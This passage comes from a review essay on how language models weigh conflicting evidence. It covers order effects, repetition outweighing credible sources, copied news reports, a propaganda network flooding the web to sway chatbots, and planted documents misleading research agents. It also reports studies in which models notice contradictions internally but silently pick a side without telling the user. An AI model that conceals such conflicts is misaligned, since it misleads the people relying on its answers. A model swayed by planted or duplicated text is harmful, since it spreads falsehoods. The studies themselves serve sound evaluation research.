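A preference for the first option doesn't explain this either. Another model checked the reasoning behind answers that were right in only one order, and judged that 85.5% of them had correctly identified the planted flaw. The models could evidently identify the flaw, but whether they counted it against the design depended on the order. In one example, a model called it a red flag that failed cases were excluded from a calculation. With the order reversed, it praised the same exclusion for isolating the effect under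 study. Ebadian and colleagues suspect that reading the flawed design first affects how the model judges the sound one, though they say they have no clear explanation.

Scoring each design separately would remove the order effect, but it lowered every model's accuracy by 4 to 19 points. Showing the two designs together helps a model identify their differences. When there are two options, it may therefore be better to ask in both orders and treat a changed answer as a sign of uncertainty.

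In the other study, order mattered much less. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, asked models for the probability that a biological hypothesis was true, such as a claim that a drug reduces the activity of a gene. The prompt contained one strongly supportive result and nine neutral ones. The researchers moved the supportive result between positions 1, 4, 7 and 10, and measured the bias in decibans, a logarithmic scale for odds:

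$$\text{bias} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\text{odds with the result first}}{\text{typical odds with it later}}$$

The bias was +0.69 when Qwen3-30B answered immediately and +0.20 when it reasoned first. It was −0.03 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is indistinguishable from zero, and −0.27 for Claude Opus 5, a slight preference for later evidence. These effects are small, since a bias of +0.69 would move a belief of 50% to 54%, and −0.27 would move it to about 48%.

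Order thus had almost no effect on Opus 5's answers here, but it did affect them when the model compared experiment designs. This may be because neutral results give a model nothing to set against the supportive one, whereas the two experiment designs were direct alternatives. Order may matter most when two pieces of text favor different answers to the same question, as Han's medical documents did.

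### Why some models favour the beginning and others the end

The studies that set documents against each other mostly found that models favour earlier text, but models sometimes favour later text. Menschikov, Kharitonov and colleagues (2025), in *Position of Uncertainty*, tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B in five languages and found that position bias depended mainly on the model, with Qwen favouring late positions. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, found that the pattern also changes as a prompt approaches the maximum length a model accepts.

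The layout of the prompt could also affect which bias appears. Han and colleagues put the question before the documents, next to the first one, while Li and colleagues put it after them, next to the last. A model that favoured text near the question would therefore show primacy in the first study and recency in the second. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) describes work in which position made little difference in practical systems, despite the bias, because misleading passages in real search results also occupied the favoured positions.

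One proposed cause is causal masking, which prevents each token from attending to later tokens. Suppose a prompt has four tokens, and each spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens. After one layer, the last token's state contains 25% of each token. In the next layer, it averages the states of all four tokens. The first token is part of every one of those states, but later tokens are part of fewer, so the shares become 52%, 27%, 15% and 6%, from first token to last. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) develops this argument mathematically and concludes that masking favours early text more strongly as layers accumulate.

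Residual connections have the opposite effect. They carry each token's own state past the attention step, so that it isn't replaced by an average of earlier text. If each of the two layers in the example takes half from a token's own state and half from attention, the shares become 26%, 19%, 16% and 39%. The two ends now have the most influence, as in *Lost in the Middle*. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) reports that, in general, more layers favour the beginning and stronger residual connections favour the end.

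Position encodings, which mark each token's position, can also make a model favour recent text by weakening attention between distant tokens. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* finds that this weakening within each layer partly offsets the effect of masking. An MIT article about that work, *Unpacking the bias of large language models*, reports that this offsetting effect can fade in models with many layers. Zehle and Aßenmacher (2026) confirm in *Can Calibration of Positional Encodings Enhance Long Context Utilization?* that the preference for recent text and the dip in the middle persist in modern models.

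The remaining possible explanation is training data. Salvatore and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Lost in the Middle*, trained models to recall lists of items. They link recency to training tasks that mostly require recent information. Primacy appeared when the task drew equally on the whole list, but only in some model designs. An older kind of network that reads one item after another showed strong primacy, while T5, which can look at the whole list at once, showed none. This supports the idea that processing text from left to right favours the beginning, although the two networks also differ in other ways.

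However, architecture alone doesn't determine whether a model favors earlier or later evidence. Training and the way the model produces its answer can reverse the preference. Igoe and colleagues trained three new models from the same Qwen3-30B, keeping its masking and position encoding. The version that outputs a probability through a separate numerical layer had a bias of +1.01 toward earlier evidence, the largest in the study. The version that states its probability immediately had a bias of +0.18, and the one that reasons first had a bias of −0.27, a small preference for later evidence.

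## Does repetition outweigh a credible source?

Changing the order of two documents adds no evidence, but repeating a claim sometimes does. Suppose a patient's discharge blood pressure was either 125 or 135, and neither is likelier at the outset. Two nurses, each right 70% of the time, took separate readings and wrote 125. A doctor who is right 80% of the time wrote 135. If all three make their mistakes independently, a careful reader multiplies the odds that each one contributes:

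$$\frac{p(125)}{p(135)} = \frac{0.7}{0.3} \times \frac{0.7}{0.3} \times \frac{0.2}{0.8} \approx 1.36$$

The nurses' two readings together give odds of 5.4 to 1 for 125, which outweigh the doctor's 4 to 1 against it, so 125 has a probability of 58%. But if the second nurse copied the first one's entry, the copy adds no evidence. The nurses' odds are then only 2.3 to 1, and the probability of 125 falls to 37%, which makes the doctor's reading more likely. On the weighing view, a model should distinguish these cases when the log shows which one applies, whereas on the surface-form view, a copy should sway it about as much as a second reading.

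Reports can also be partly independent, as when two nurses use the same faulty cuff. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) tested models on such reports in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*. Each problem had six reports about a yes/no fact, three from each of two sources, and each report had a 65% chance of being right. The prompt also gave the correlation between the errors of reports from the same source. Three agreeing reports from one source should count as three independent reports when the correlation is 0, as 1.70 when it is 0.3, as 1.27 when it is 0.6, and as one when it is 1.

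Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probability on all but at most two of 2,976 problems. Weaker models counted the same evidence several times. When three reports together gave only as much evidence as one, Claude Haiku 5.5 (with extended thinking off) treated them as 2.9 reports, Qwen2.5-32B as 3.4 and Gemma 3 27B as 5.5.

Real documents don't state how correlated their reports are. When the prompt described the dependence only in words, Opus matched the exact answer in 319 of 998 problems and Sol in 435. They couldn't have matched it every time, because that answer used numbers the prompt didn't include. Telling models to count each source once didn't reliably help. Opus and Sol followed that instruction perfectly, which made their answers worse whenever the reports contained separate evidence.

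### A government agency against a repeated post

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert tested whether repetition outweighs credibility. They started with 373 fictional people, buildings, products and other things, and changed one detail at a time to make 7,440 pairs of tables. For example, the two tables in a pair might give different birth dates for the same woman. Both versions were equally plausible, and no model could know the answer from training. Each table named as its source an invented government agency, newspaper, social media user or private individual. Thirteen open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, had to choose between the two values.

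To isolate the effect of the source, the researchers compared the probability of answer A with and without source names:

$$\text{source preference} = p(A \mid \text{tables with sources}) - p(A \mid \text{tables without sources})$$

If a model gives A a probability of 50% without sources and 65% when A comes from a government agency and B from a social media user, its preference for the agency is 15 percentage points. The researchers showed every pair in both orders to control for position bias.

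All 13 models preferred a table with a named source to one marked as having no source. Eleven ranked both governments and newspapers above both kinds of individual, and the overall ranking put governments first. Models also preferred newspapers with a larger circulation. This preference disappeared when the researchers labelled the same numbers as article IDs. The models were therefore responding to what the numbers meant, which fits the weighing view well.

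The researchers then gave the social media side extra support in three ways. The table shows how much each changed the models' preference on average.

| Support for the social media value | Copies of its table | Users named | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two users named above one table | 1 | 2 | 6.17 |
| One user's table shown twice | 2 | 1 | 30.04 |
| Two users, each with a copy | 2 | 2 | 33.90 |

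The models kept preferring the government's value when two social media users shared one table, but every model switched to the social media value when a single user's table appeared twice. This is nearly the opposite of how a careful reader would respond, since a second user adds some evidence and a second copy of the same table adds none.

One can work out how much evidence the models took the copy to be. Multiplying the odds of an answer by $k$ raises its probability by at most

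$$\frac{\sqrt{k} - 1}{\sqrt{k} + 1}$$

A rise of 30 points therefore requires $k$ to be at least 3.5. The correct value of $k$ for a copy is 1, but the repeated table had at least as much effect as a new, independent source that is right 78% of the time should have.

Some of the preferences that repetition reversed were weak. Gemma 3 4B favoured governments over social media users by only 3.4 points, so a small shift could reverse that preference. But repetition also reversed a stronger one. The same model favoured governments over unattributed tables by 29.6 points, and repeating the unattributed table shifted that by 45.9 points.

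The models also had to pick an answer without reasoning first. In a separate test without repeated tables, Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", which is the sensible reply to two equally plausible tables with no sources. Nine of the 13 models gave it an average probability of 20% or less, and two gave it 0.2%. Qwen2.5 32B gave it 59.4%, so some models might have declined to choose in the repetition tests if they had been given that option.

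Instructing the models to assess the sources and disregard simple repetition weakened the effect, but only the largest Llama model went back to its original ranking.

Training worked better. The researchers made a copy of Gemma 3 4B and trained it to answer as the original model did when nothing was repeated. If $f_t$ is the original model, $f_s$ the copy in training, $U$ a prompt without repetition and $R$ the same prompt with one table repeated, the training minimised

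$$\mathcal{L} = 0.2\,D_{KL}\big(f_t(U)\,\|\,f_s(U)\big) + 0.8\,D_{KL}\big(f_t(U)\,\|\,f_s(R)\big)$$

$D_{KL}$ measures how far the copy's answer probabilities are from the original's. The first term preserves the model's ordinary preferences, and the second penalises it for changing its answer when a table appears twice.

This training, together with an instruction to consider credibility, cut the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55, when a government source faced an unattributed table. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. The training examples had used only newspapers and private individuals, so the effect extended to new kinds of source. This supports the training-and-task view, but the result comes from one small model and one format. The researchers acknowledge that a program could simply delete the duplicates in tables this simple.

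### Paraphrases and separate documents

Repeated text on the web is often reworded, which makes it harder to delete. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) tested whether several versions of one argument persuade a model more than several different arguments. The test set, GroupQA, has 1,635 contested yes/no questions, such as whether nuclear power is renewable, and 15,058 web documents. Naphade recorded each model's answer without documents, then added up to ten documents that opposed it, either distinct web documents or paraphrases of a single one.

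The flip rate here is the share of answers that the added documents changed. The flip threshold is the average number of documents needed to change an answer, counting only the questions where the answer did change.

| Model | Flip rate, distinct | Flip rate, paraphrased | Threshold, distinct | Threshold, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
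| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

Naphade concludes from the flip rates that models favour redundant evidence. But the thresholds point the other way, since distinct documents changed answers sooner in all four models. Part of the explanation may be that paraphrases also changed some answers that distinct documents never did, and those stubborn questions raise the average. For DeepSeek, suppose that paraphrases worked as quickly as distinct documents on 67.6% of the questions. The remaining 8.9% must then have needed an average of

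$$\frac{76.5 \times 2.01 - 67.6 \times 1.52}{76.5 - 67.6} \approx 5.7 \text{ paraphrases}$$

For the other models, the figure is between 5.3 and 8.4. GroupQA has only about 4.6 documents on each side of an average question, whereas a model can write as many paraphrases as needed. Paraphrases may therefore have flipped more answers partly because some questions ran out of distinct documents. Naphade's results for Llama fit this explanation, because distinct documents changed more answers when there were only one or two, and paraphrases changed more when there were more of them.

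The results therefore don't establish that paraphrases persuade better than the same number of separate documents, but they suggest that additional paraphrases influence answers when they shouldn't. A threshold above 1 means that some answers changed only at the second paraphrase or later, although the first had already given the whole argument.

Repetition had less influence when the prompt already contained a document on each side. Distinct documents then influenced Llama more than paraphrases did, though paraphrases still sometimes had the stronger effect in smaller models. Llama was also 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer when the document supporting it came first.

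Asking for step-by-step reasoning changed the average probability of "yes" by less than half a percentage point. This is only weak evidence that reasoning doesn't help, because the models reasoned only after giving a first answer, and shifts in opposite directions would cancel out in the average.

Naphade also asked Llama which document's removal would change its answer most, then removed each document in turn to check. Llama named the right one on 26% of 200 questions. Guessing among nine documents would be right about 11% of the time, so Llama did better than chance, but was too inaccurate to rely on. The test is also hard when several documents make the same point, since removing any one of them may change the answer very little.

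### Reprints of one news report

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found in *Copies Are Not Confirmations* that 18.9% of 200,000 English-language news articles had a near-copy at another outlet. Most of the copies they checked came from news agencies, newspapers with the same owner, or syndication. They then gave four models invented claims about invented people, with one or more supporting reports, and asked whether each claim was true. The table shows the percentage of 80 false claims that the models accepted.

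| Model | One report | Three copies, three outlets | Three copies, one outlet | Three wordings, three outlets | Three copies, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 71 | 0 | 34 | 74 |
| Phi-4 | 21 | 90 | 62 | 97 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 61 | 100 | 0 |

The models had no way to tell that the claims were false, and they accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates. The relevant result is therefore how acceptance changed as copies were added. Three reprints made the two small models far more likely to accept a claim, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise from 64% to 76% could be due to chance. But Pro accepted every claim that came in three different wordings. Newspapers often reword agency stories, so different wording is weak evidence that reporters gathered the facts separately.

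The result for Llama 3.2 3B is hard to reconcile with *Whose Facts Win?*, which tested the same model. *Whose Facts Win?* found that repeating one user's table was enough to change the model's choice, and that attributing the same table to a second user had little effect. Here, the model never accepted a claim when all three copies came from one outlet, but usually did when they came from different outlets. The tasks may explain the difference, because a model that has to pick one of two values may choose the more frequent one, while a model that has to judge a single claim can reject it.

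More copies didn't always make models more likely to accept a claim. With ten copies from different outlets instead of three, acceptance fell from 71% to 44% for Llama and from 90% to 50% for Phi-4. When the three identical reports carried the names of Reuters, AP and BBC News instead of invented outlets, acceptance fell to 55% for Phi-4 and 50% for Pro. Metales and colleagues suggest that identical text from three rival organisations may look suspicious.

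The note about a shared source had almost no effect on the small models, but it made Pro reject every claim, including the true ones. A model that counted the copies as one report should have accepted about 64%, so Pro seems to have treated the note as a warning about the claim. Such labels can also be false, and *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a claimed origin changes how much weight models give to evidence even when nothing in the text confirms it.

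Removing copies before the model reads them avoids some of these problems. In a simulated news stream, Metales and colleagues showed each model only one report from every group of near-copies. The models accepted 10 to 24 percentage points fewer of the copied lies, and at most 4.2 points fewer of the true claims. But the program that searched for matching text found none of the 600 copies that three language models had reworded. A second program, which compared the names and figures in two articles, caught most of the reworded copies. It caught only 17% of the articles that journalists had based on a shared source, because journalists usually add details of their own.

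### Planted falsehoods on the open web

A Moscow-based propaganda network called Pravda has tried repetition on a much larger scale. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Its apparent aim was to influence chatbots by flooding the pages they search and learn from.

A later test gives some reason to doubt that flooding the web with a false story is enough to make chatbots repeat it. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, put questions based on false stories from Russia, China and Iran to popular chatbots and search engines. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, Huo (2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did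 worse than the chatbots.

This is evidence against the idea that a model simply repeats the most common claim, but it doesn't measure the effect of repetition, which would require comparing stories with many copies to stories with few. The chatbots' training data may also have included the false stories and articles debunking them, whereas the models in the laboratory tests had no training data about the invented people. If the weighing view is right, repetition should do less harm when a model already has good reason to reject a claim. Even in controlled tests, repeating text doesn't always influence a model. For example, repeating a rule did not help in a November 2026 study of translation.

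*As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports a separate NewsGuard audit of false claims favourable to China. Ten Western chatbots failed to debunk the claims 24% of the time. Seven Chinese chatbots failed 53% of the time, mainly because they often declined to answer.

NewsGuard also reports that Microsoft's Copilot cited AmigoNews, part of a network of 13 fake news sites, for a false story about a petition to impeach Taiwan's president. If all 13 sites ran the story, a model that counted outlets would count one publisher 13 times. Deleting identical text wouldn't help if each site had reworded the story.

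## Do models notice a contradiction, and does its kind matter?

A model given two conflicting values may choose badly because it didn't notice the conflict. It may also notice the conflict but resolve it badly, or resolve it well without mentioning it. In the patient's log, the nurse gives the discharge reading as 125 and the doctor gives it as 135. A careful model would notice the contradiction, work out which entry to rely on (or that it has no basis for choosing), and mention the conflict in its answer.

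Most of the experiments so far can't separate noticing a contradiction from reporting it. Small models usually named one capital of the invented country without mentioning the other two, and most models in *Whose Facts Win?* gave little probability to "Can't be answered". Either result could mean that the models missed the contradiction, or noticed it and didn't report it.

*Silent Arbitration* (2026) compares noticing a contradiction with mentioning it, using instructions that give a model two conflicting personas with equal authority. When asked directly whether the personas were compatible, models called them incompatible in 33% of replies and mentioned a tension in another 63%. During ordinary tasks, they called the personas incompatible in only 7% of replies, mentioned a tension in 43%, and mentioned neither in 50%. The models were clearly able to recognise the conflict when asked, but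 the question draws attention to it, so they may not have noticed it during the tasks.

### Six kinds of conflict

Yang and colleagues used ContextConflict, a set of 5,781 items they released in September 2026, to test whether the kind of conflict matters. About 70% of the items come unchanged from existing datasets. For the rest, GPT-5 wrote conflicting evidence or added dates. A conflict counts as explicit if a reader can detect it with at most one inference step, and as implicit if detecting it takes two or more.

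| Kind of conflict | Items | Implicit | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated facts | 960 | 93.5% | Where was a researcher in 2030, if one page puts him at Cleveland State University in the early 2000s and another, from 2038, marks his 14 years at Macquarie University? |
| Misinformation | 1,004 | 37.1% | One passage says that metformin helps to clear lung scarring in mice, and two false ones say that drugs of this kind don't. |
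| Reasoning | 787 | 25.4% | Two chains of reasoning about one patient end in different diagnoses, and one chain contains a mistake. |
| Level of detail | 1,020 | 7.4% | One diagnosis names a broad syndrome and the other names the specific germ responsible. |
| Viewpoint | 1,010 | 49.5% | Some sources say that a longer school day raises achievement, and others that it costs pupils sleep. |
| Shared names | 1,000 | 0.0% | Two documents describe different people called Peter Cusack. |

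Questions about dated facts, misinformation and reasoning have one right answer. For the other three kinds, a good answer draws on all the documents, so Yang and colleagues scored how evenly each model used them. They did this with the same Shapley shares they used to find the preference for earlier documents. The next table gives the percentage accuracy of five of the seven models on the questions with one right answer.

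| Model | Dated facts | Misinformation | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.0 | 61.5 | 43.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.9 | 54.6 | 44.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.7 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64.5 | 51.4 | 44.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.5 | 27.5 | 24.8 |

OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since, so these scores probably understate what the best models of late 2026 can do. The differences between kinds of conflict are also hard to interpret. Conflicts over dated facts were nearly all implicit, yet the larger models did best on them. Conflicts in reasoning were mostly explicit but were hardest for the best models, so how hard a conflict is to spot can't explain the ranking. Each kind also comes from different datasets, so the scores partly measure how hard the questions are.

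The misinformation questions also test knowledge. Nothing in the metformin passages marks two of them as false, so a model that hasn't learned the research has little basis for identifying them, and one that follows the majority gets the answer wrong. GPT-5's lead on these questions may be partly an artefact, since it wrote some of the false passages.

A few of the labels look debatable too. In one reasoning item, the question is whether Miroslav Venhoda, a Czech choral conductor who wrote a book on Gregorian chant, loved music. According to one statement, people who write such books are often enthusiastic about music. According to another, a scholar may study chant out of historical interest. The expected answer is "Uncertain", which, under the prompt's instructions, applies only when lines of reasoning conflict. But both statements can be true, and neither establishes whether Venhoda loved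 music.

### Looking for a conflict inside the model

To find out whether models register conflicts internally, Yang and colleagues made a second version of each item without the conflict, usually by removing evidence. For the metformin question, they kept only the true passage. They gave both versions to Llama 3.1 8B and recorded its hidden state at every layer, which is the list of numbers that the layer passes on to the next. At each layer they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the hidden state $h$ whether the prompt contained a conflict:

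$$p(\text{conflict} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The researchers measured success by the AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random conflicting prompt above a random consistent one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

For most kinds of conflict, the AUC rose above 0.85 in the middle and later layers. It peaked earliest for conflicts involving dated facts and shared names, while those involving reasoning and misinformation became detectable later. For viewpoints, the AUC peaked in the middle layers and then declined, and for level of detail, it dipped in the middle layers. The order was similar in GPT-OSS-20B, which has a different design.

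Implicit conflicts were harder to detect. The AUC stayed high throughout when sources openly argued for or against a claim, but stayed near chance when news outlets with different politics reported the same event with different emphasis. *WikiContradict*, an earlier benchmark of real contradictions in Wikipedia, found a similar weakness in models' answers. Every model its human raters assessed struggled to reflect the contradiction between two passages, especially when seeing it required reasoning.

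However, removing evidence also shortens the prompt, so a probe could tell a three-passage prompt from a one-passage prompt without detecting any contradiction. This difference in length might explain why shared names became detectable so early, since the consistent version describes one person and the conflicting version describes several. It can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers also removed articles from the news items, and the probe did little better than guessing on those.

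Even a perfect probe can find information that the model doesn't use, because researchers train the probe to find it, while the model's later layers may not use it. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, a classifier could usually read the current value from Qwen2.5-7B's internal state even when the model answered with an old one. To show that a model relies on the information, researchers have to change it in the internal state and see whether the answer changes.

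### Choosing a side without saying so

Assefa and Cho (2026), in *Hidden Commitment*, did this with Qwen 0.8B, a very small model. Each prompt contained a question and two documents with incompatible answers. They averaged the model's hidden states at layer 13 for cases where it answered from the first document ($\mu_1$) and from the second ($\mu_2$). The difference gives a direction:

$$v = \frac{\mu_2 - \mu_1}{\lVert \mu_2 - \mu_1 \rVert}$$

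Without any change, the model answered from the second document 51.5% of the time. Pushing its hidden state along $v$ raised this to 74.7%, and pushing the other way lowered it to 32.2%. A push in a random direction had almost no effect, so $v$ helps determine which document the model follows. The neurons that feed $v$ were also more active when the documents contradicted each other than when they agreed. Both prompts in this comparison contained two documents, a control that the probe experiment lacked.

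The model's choice of document and whether it tells the user about the conflict seem to depend on different things. The signal that best predicted disclosure appeared at layer 17, just before the reply began, whereas the choice of document was clearest at layer 13, as the model wrote its answer. Even when the prompt asked the model to describe any disagreement before answering, it did so only 35.3% of the time. In one case, the documents gave 1996 and 1989 as the release date of the first Pokémon game, and the model answered "1989" without mentioning the disagreement.

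Assefa and Cho then took 109 questions on which the model had ignored this instruction. Pushing its state towards disclosure made it mention the conflict on 29 of them, and adding a second push, away from one-sided answers, raised this to 46. Gemma 3 1B showed a similar separation between choosing and disclosing, but they tested the disclosure pushes only on Qwen.

There is less direct evidence for larger models, but their written reasoning offers some clues. Luo and colleagues found that only about a third of answers to their multiple-choice questions pointed out that the document contradicted what the model knew. Gemini 3.5 Flash and the two open models mentioned the conflict much more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user, so they had noticed more than they reported. Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned it more often in the explanation.

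All five models were much more likely to keep the correct answer when they pointed out the conflict. Pointing it out may not have caused this, since a model that knows a subject well is more likely to do both. Gemini and Qwen sometimes pointed out the conflict and still gave the document's false answer.

### Steering a model towards all of the evidence

Yang and colleagues also tried to make models use conflicting documents more evenly, by changing their hidden states without further training. The method has four steps:

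1. For 20% of the items, run the model once with all the evidence and once with each piece alone, and record the hidden states.
2. Average the states from the single pieces at each layer. This average, $\mu$, represents a model that gives every piece the same weight.
3. Calculate the direction from the usual state with all the evidence, $c$, to that average. With bars for averages over the items, the direction is

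$$u = \frac{\bar{\mu} - \bar{c}}{\lVert \bar{\mu} - \bar{c} \rVert}$$

4. On the remaining items, add $u$ to the model's hidden state as it writes, either for the first token only or for every token.

Applying this to every token raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 19.5% to 38.7% on dated facts, from 27.5% to 35.4% on misinformation and from 24.8% to 37.0% on reasoning. Its summaries also drew on the documents more evenly. GPT-OSS-20B improved from 35.7% to 45.7% on reasoning but only from 63.2% to 64.1% on dated facts. Its summaries became slightly less balanced when documents differed in level of detail, although the paper describes the gains in balance as consistent.

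Yang and colleagues take the gains as evidence that favouring the first document causes many of the errors. But another method, which makes a model rely more on its context, produced 54% to 79% of the gains in Llama's accuracy, so much of the improvement is possible without correcting a preference for early evidence. The average in step 2 also comes from shorter prompts with a single piece of evidence, so the push may partly undo the effects of prompt length. And because Yang and colleagues' method doesn't use the signal that the probes found, its success doesn't show that models use it.

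### What a good answer looks like

The right way to handle a conflict depends on what caused it. In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) collected 458 questions with an average of 9.2 Google results each. Trained annotators sorted the questions by the kind of disagreement among the results. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning switched on, answered in the appropriate way. The last column shows how often it did so when the prompt named the kind of conflict.

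| Kind | Example question | A good answer | No help (%) | Kind named (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? | Gives the date without raising doubts | 78.4 | 90.1 |
| Compatible answers | Who has the biggest airport? | Covers both land area and passenger numbers | 83.3 | 94.7 |
| Conflicting opinions or research | Is fasting good for people with diabetes? | Summarises each side neutrally | 36.2 | 87.9 |
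| Outdated or false information | How many people have been on the International Space Station? | Gives the latest or correct figure | 74.2 | 80.3 |

The space station question shows why the kind of contradiction matters. A poor answer gave 258 visitors as of May 2022 and added that other sources reported over 260, as if the sources disagreed. A good answer gave 279 as of March 2024 and mentioned the lower numbers as older figures. But when sources disagree over opinions or research, giving only one answer is a mistake. Gemini often made this mistake, and it also often hedged when there was a clear answer.

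Naming the kind of conflict more than doubled the score on opinions and research, with the same search results. This supports the training-and-task view, since the model could evidently write a balanced answer but often didn't by default. The label probably also indicated which style of answer the grader would reward. When the model identified the kind itself before answering, the score rose to 73.3%, but on questions with no conflict it fell from 78.4% to 74.7%. A general request for balance may help less, since *ConflictScore* (2026) found only limited gains from such prompts.

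These disagreements are fairly common. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* found that up to 25% of unambiguous questions returned conflicting results in Google Search. Misinformation seems much rarer, since Cattan and colleagues found that it caused the conflict in only five of their 458 questions.

Other benchmarks require more detailed answers. *Consensus or Conflict?* requires a model to list every valid answer and identify which pairs conflict. ConfRAG (Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses conflicting web pages. According to *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), ConfRAG separately scores how well a model groups the answers, how many answers it covers, and how many of the reasons behind them it includes. A reply could therefore score well on the answers while leaving out why the sources disagree.

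### When two standards disagree

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark has 3,602 questions, each with two to four abstracts of biomedical studies. If the studies genuinely disagree, the model must commit to one main conclusion and mention the opposing findings as limitations, rather than give a neutral summary. Two reviewers confirmed the expected conclusions, favouring stronger evidence such as randomised trials.

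One question was how a gene variant affects the risk of colorectal cancer. Qwen3.6-35B listed the opposing studies without choosing between them. Gemini 3.6 Flash concluded that the variant reduces the risk, citing a meta-analysis among the abstracts. Qwen's answer fails Zhang's standard because it doesn't commit to a conclusion. It would probably pass the standard that Cattan and colleagues apply to conflicting research, while Gemini's might fail for taking a side.

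The choice of standard could change the overall scores just as much. Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on 780 questions with genuine disagreements, 6,240 answers in all. Even when the prompt named the kind of conflict and explained how to handle it, only about 14% matched the expected conclusion. The main reason for failure was the lack of a preferred conclusion, which accounted for 3,718 answers. If a grader wanted neutral summaries and accepted all of those answers but no others, the pass rate would be

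$$\frac{3718}{6240} \approx 60\%$$

The true figure would differ, because some undecided answers would be poor summaries and some answers that took a side might still describe the disagreement fairly. But the same answers could look like a near-total failure or a moderate success, depending on how they are judged.

Some of the remaining failures may be reasonable disagreements with the reviewers. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the highest score, 33.9%, and in 41.9% of its failures it reached a conclusion that one of the abstracts supported but the reviewers had not chosen. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that other interpretations can have partial support. They ran GPT-6.1 Terra with reasoning switched off and Gemini with minimal reasoning, so both might compare the studies better with more reasoning.

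Still, style only partly explains the low scores. Naming the kind of conflict and explaining the rule raised the share of answers that committed to a conclusion from 10.0% to 20.4%, but agreement with the reviewers rose by only 0.9 percentage points. In Cattan and colleagues' tests, similar help fixed most of the inappropriate answers about opinions and research. Instructions seem to change how a model presents a disagreement more easily than they improve its judgment of which study is stronger.

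The models also had trouble recognising genuine disagreements. On average, they attributed 34.9% of them to differences in study conditions, such as the cells used. GPT-6.1 Terra was the most accurate overall at identifying the kind of evidence, at 79.0%. When the abstracts didn't answer the question, the eight models recognised this 76.7% of the time on average. When the prompt said that the abstracts didn't answer the question and explained what to do, the four best models declined to answer at least 99% of the time.

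### Following the document, correcting it or declining

Researchers disagree about whether a model should follow a document that contradicts established knowledge. FaithEval includes false documents to test whether a model stays faithful to its context, so a model that corrects the document fails. Luo and colleagues used FaithEval's documents but treated the model's trained answer as correct. Each standard suits a different task. A model summarising a novel should follow the text even where it contradicts history, but a model answering a medical question should not repeat a dangerous error from a document.

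Refusing and correcting can both prevent that error, but they have different drawbacks. When Luo and colleagues asked for documents such as official leaflets based on false information, Claude Sonnet 5 often refused, while GPT-5.4 more often wrote the text and corrected the claim. A correction gives the user something usable, but only if the model detects the false claim. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) treats declining as the right answer to 128 of its 736 questions, so a model that always gives its best guess can't get full marks.

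Sometimes a model can resolve a contradiction by checking other records. *DRNOISE* (2026) tested research agents, which search for documents and combine what they find. It left all the accurate records in place and added one plausible document that directly stated a wrong answer. This cut the accuracy of an agent running on GPT-5.4 by 48 percentage points. Presenting both values as equally credible would be a poor answer, because the records showed which one was right.

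When other records can't settle a conflict, the most useful reply may be to ask someone to check. *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (2026) applies this standard to due-diligence reports, which describe the risks of a business deal. The researchers planted 73 conflicting figures in the files for 11 reports. To pass, a report must point out the discrepancy, describe the figures accurately and say that someone needs to reconcile them. By that standard, a model reading the patient's log should report both 125 and 135 and ask the staff to confirm the discharge reading.

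## Do the same patterns appear when text conflicts with images, speech, rules or users?

A conflict like the one between 125 and 135 can also arise when only one value is in a document. A nurse might attach a photo of the monitor showing 125 and type 135 underneath, or a doctor might tell the model that its answer is wrong. If order, repetition and familiarity have the same effects in these cases, the effects come from how models combine inputs in general. Cleaning up the documents would then remove only some of these effects.

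### The same image before and after the text

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Judgments*, paired 480 images and 480 voice recordings with short texts that contradicted them. In one of their illustrations, the speaker in a recording says that a meeting starts at 9 a.m. and the user types 8 a.m. The prompt told the model to answer from the attachment, so each question had a right answer. This instruction always came first and the question always came last. Only the attachment and the text traded places. If $A$ is the share of answers that match the attachment, the order effect is

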